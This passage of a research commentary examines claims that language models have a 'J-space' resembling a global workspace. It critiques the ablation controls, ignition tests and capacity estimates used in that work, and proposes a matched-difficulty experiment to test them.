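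Gurnee and colleagues think the model writes down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This explanation fits GWT well, but writing out the steps also gives the model more computation and a chance to detect mistakes, and it usually raises the score even before ablation. The ablation also spares likely outputs, so it leaves an intermediate result intact at the moment the model writes it down.

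To separate these explanations, the researchers could have the model write the same amount of text without recording intermediate results, for example by restating the problem. They could also supply some intermediate results and have the model do the remaining steps silently. If the J-space holds the results of the silent steps, the damage should depend on how many there are, even when text length and baseline accuracy are the same.

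### What to compare the ablation with

Removing any ten directions might do some harm, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed random ones and compared the effects on two-step questions and ordinary text prediction. Their chart of the fourteen tasks compares the ablated Sonnet with an intact Haiku, which gives a sense of how severe the damage was but can't show whether the impaired tasks were just easier to disrupt.

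Random directions are also a fairly weak control, because the state usually contains little of any one of them and removing it changes little. Wang and Reid improved on this by removing the lens directions for ten random words, which left 97% of Qwen's previously correct answers intact. Removing the ten directions that best matched the current state left 64% intact. Both sets came from the lens, so the difference depends on which concepts the directions represent. But the random words were mostly irrelevant to the question, so the model probably wasn't using their directions.

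A better control would remove directions that are just as active but lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used control disturbances of the same size as the ablation in their experiment on how Claude describes experiences. Similar controls on all fourteen tasks would help show whether the damage was specific to the J-space.

A model may also succeed at a task after ablation, even if the task depends on the J-space, because it recovers what was removed. Ouro passes information through its layers four times. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept in the second pass, all 42 of its correct answers stayed correct, apparently because later passes worked the concept out again. When they removed ten directions in the same pass, only 6 stayed correct. Claude doesn't repeat its layers, but a later layer could still recover a missing concept from earlier tokens.

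Finally, Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. Adopting this definition would make the finding that automatic tasks survive ablation true by definition, so researchers would need another way to classify the tasks before seeing the results.

### Mixed words and ignition

Dehaene and Naccache regard the discovery of the J-space as a landmark, but in the first draft of their commentary they wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. Earlier layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on suddenly. At the threshold, the J-space should respond on some runs and not on others.

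In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues then took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the numbers that represent the country's name with a weighted mixture of the numbers for two countries' names. They gradually changed the mixture from one country to the other, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

In the early layers, the model's state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Other measurements suggest that the J-space starts to carry meaningful content at about the same depth. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the responses in the middle and late layers formed two clusters, especially in the J-space.

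The experiment is much like a no-report paradigm. Nobody asked the model which country it had read, so the switch can't come from preparing to answer that question. The main measurement also didn't use the lens.

However, a mixture of France and China tests which of two concepts dominates. One gets weaker as the other gets stronger, so the experiment can't show whether a single faint concept enters the J-space all at once. The sharp switch could also come from recognising the word. The model has to settle on one country to make sense of the sentence, and a circuit that did this would respond abruptly even if it broadcast nothing. The switch appeared in the whole state, most of which lies outside the J-space.

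Ordinary amplification over many layers could produce a similarly sharp boundary. If each stage squared the ratio between the two countries, a 60:40 mixture would become 69:31, then 84:16 and then 96:4. But the boundary should then keep getting sharper with depth, and Gurnee and colleagues found it about equally sharp from the 38% point onwards. This is modest evidence for a distinct transition. Varying the strength of a single image, as Dehaene and Naccache proposed, would be a better test of ignition.

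Wang and Reid measured the share of the mixture range over which the response went from 10% to 90%. A response that changed in proportion to the mixture would take 0.8 of the range. Qwen's response took 0.10, which is a sharp switch, and Ouro's took 0.55, which is nearly gradual. Further training on reasoning reduced Ouro's figure to 0.20. Wang and Reid still found that swaps could redirect Ouro's answers, so an abrupt switch doesn't seem necessary for the J-space to affect reasoning.

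### One workspace or many representations

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether two tasks compete for the J-space, as GWT predicts. In later tests, Claude could hold two concepts at once, but its performance fell when it had to hold a concept while doing multi-step arithmetic. They describe the loss as moderate.

Two tasks are harder than one even if they don't share a workspace, because the prompt is longer and the model has more instructions to follow. A useful control would pair the arithmetic with an equally difficult routine task that seems not to need the J-space, such as keeping lines to a certain length. If arithmetic performance fell more with a second task that needed the J-space than with the control task, competition for a shared store would be the more likely explanation.

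Estimates of capacity vary for similar reasons. The J-space typically contains about 25 active directions, but many represent closely related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. Wang and Reid found an average of 0.7 words in Qwen with one way of reading the lens and 2.0 with another, and concluded that these numbers reflected the limits of the lens more than the model's memory.

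Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long consider whether the J-space is a unified stream or just a set of representations. This matters because a model could have thousands of directions that different circuits share without having a single store in which they compete. The best evidence for a single store comes from lists that change category. When Claude read several animals and then a colour, colour words quickly replaced the animals in the lens. But this could have happened because the model was predicting more colours, not because there was no room left for animals. Researchers could test this by telling the model to remember the animals for a later question and checking whether the colours still displaced them.

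Others doubt that the theory applies at all. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) notes a dispute over whether researchers have stretched GWT beyond its basic definitions to fit language models. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture, and acknowledge that Claude has no clearly separate modules and no recurrent loops within a single pass. Their experiments could support the narrower claim that a model reasons through a small shared set of representations, even if it lacks other features of a global workspace.

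### A test with matched difficulty

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) is a useful precedent, although it isn't about workspaces. The experiments test whether an ablation harms spatial reasoning in particular or harder tasks in general. Some comparisons use four options and the same prompt format for every task, while others match the depth of reasoning or adjust for baseline accuracy. The experiments also track whether the model finishes its answer. In a 32-billion-parameter model, ablation cut the share of mental-rotation questions with a usable answer from 77% to 40%, so some of the lost accuracy came from a lack of usable answers rather than from incorrect rotations.

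A similar test of the J-space could go as follows.

1. Write routine and flexible tasks that use the same hidden fact, with one-step and two-step versions of each. If the fact is a passage's language, a routine task could be to choose the next word, and a two-step version could require the word to match both the language and the tense. Flexible tasks could ask for the language itself, or for the currency of a country where people speak it.
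2. Decide which tasks are routine before running any ablation, according to how closely they resemble ordinary text prediction.
3. Give every question four options and a prompt of about the same length.
4. Choose questions on which the intact model is equally accurate and equally confident for routine and flexible tasks. Then check the match on new questions, to avoid regression to the mean.
5. Remove the active J-space directions in one condition. In another, remove equally active directions outside the J-space, adjusted so that both ablations disturb ordinary text prediction by the same amount.

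With the success rates from the earlier example, the two explanations make different predictions for the J-space ablation:

| Task | Before ablation | If only the number of steps matters | If flexible tasks need the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, one step | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Flexible, one step | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Routine, two steps | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Flexible, two steps | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

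The important comparison is between routine and flexible tasks with the same number of steps. The control ablation is just as important, because if it also harmed flexible tasks more than routine ones, the flexible tasks would probably just be more fragile.

The researchers would check the results with swaps. They would make them at every token, including those in the passage, insert the same amount of the new concept each time, and measure the change in the odds of the predicted answer. If the model failed a flexible task after ablation and its answer also followed the swap, general damage would be unlikely to explain both results. If a routine task survived ablation and a full-strength swap didn't change the odds of the predicted answer, that would be much better evidence that the task bypasses the J-space than survival alone.

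Matching difficulty also risks overcontrol. The easiest flexible questions may be ones that appeared so often in training that they have become routine for the model. A researcher who chose only those would equalize the model's accuracy on the two groups by removing the flexibility. It would be safer to invent facts for the flexible questions, such as an imaginary country and its currency, and to match difficulty by making the routine questions harder.
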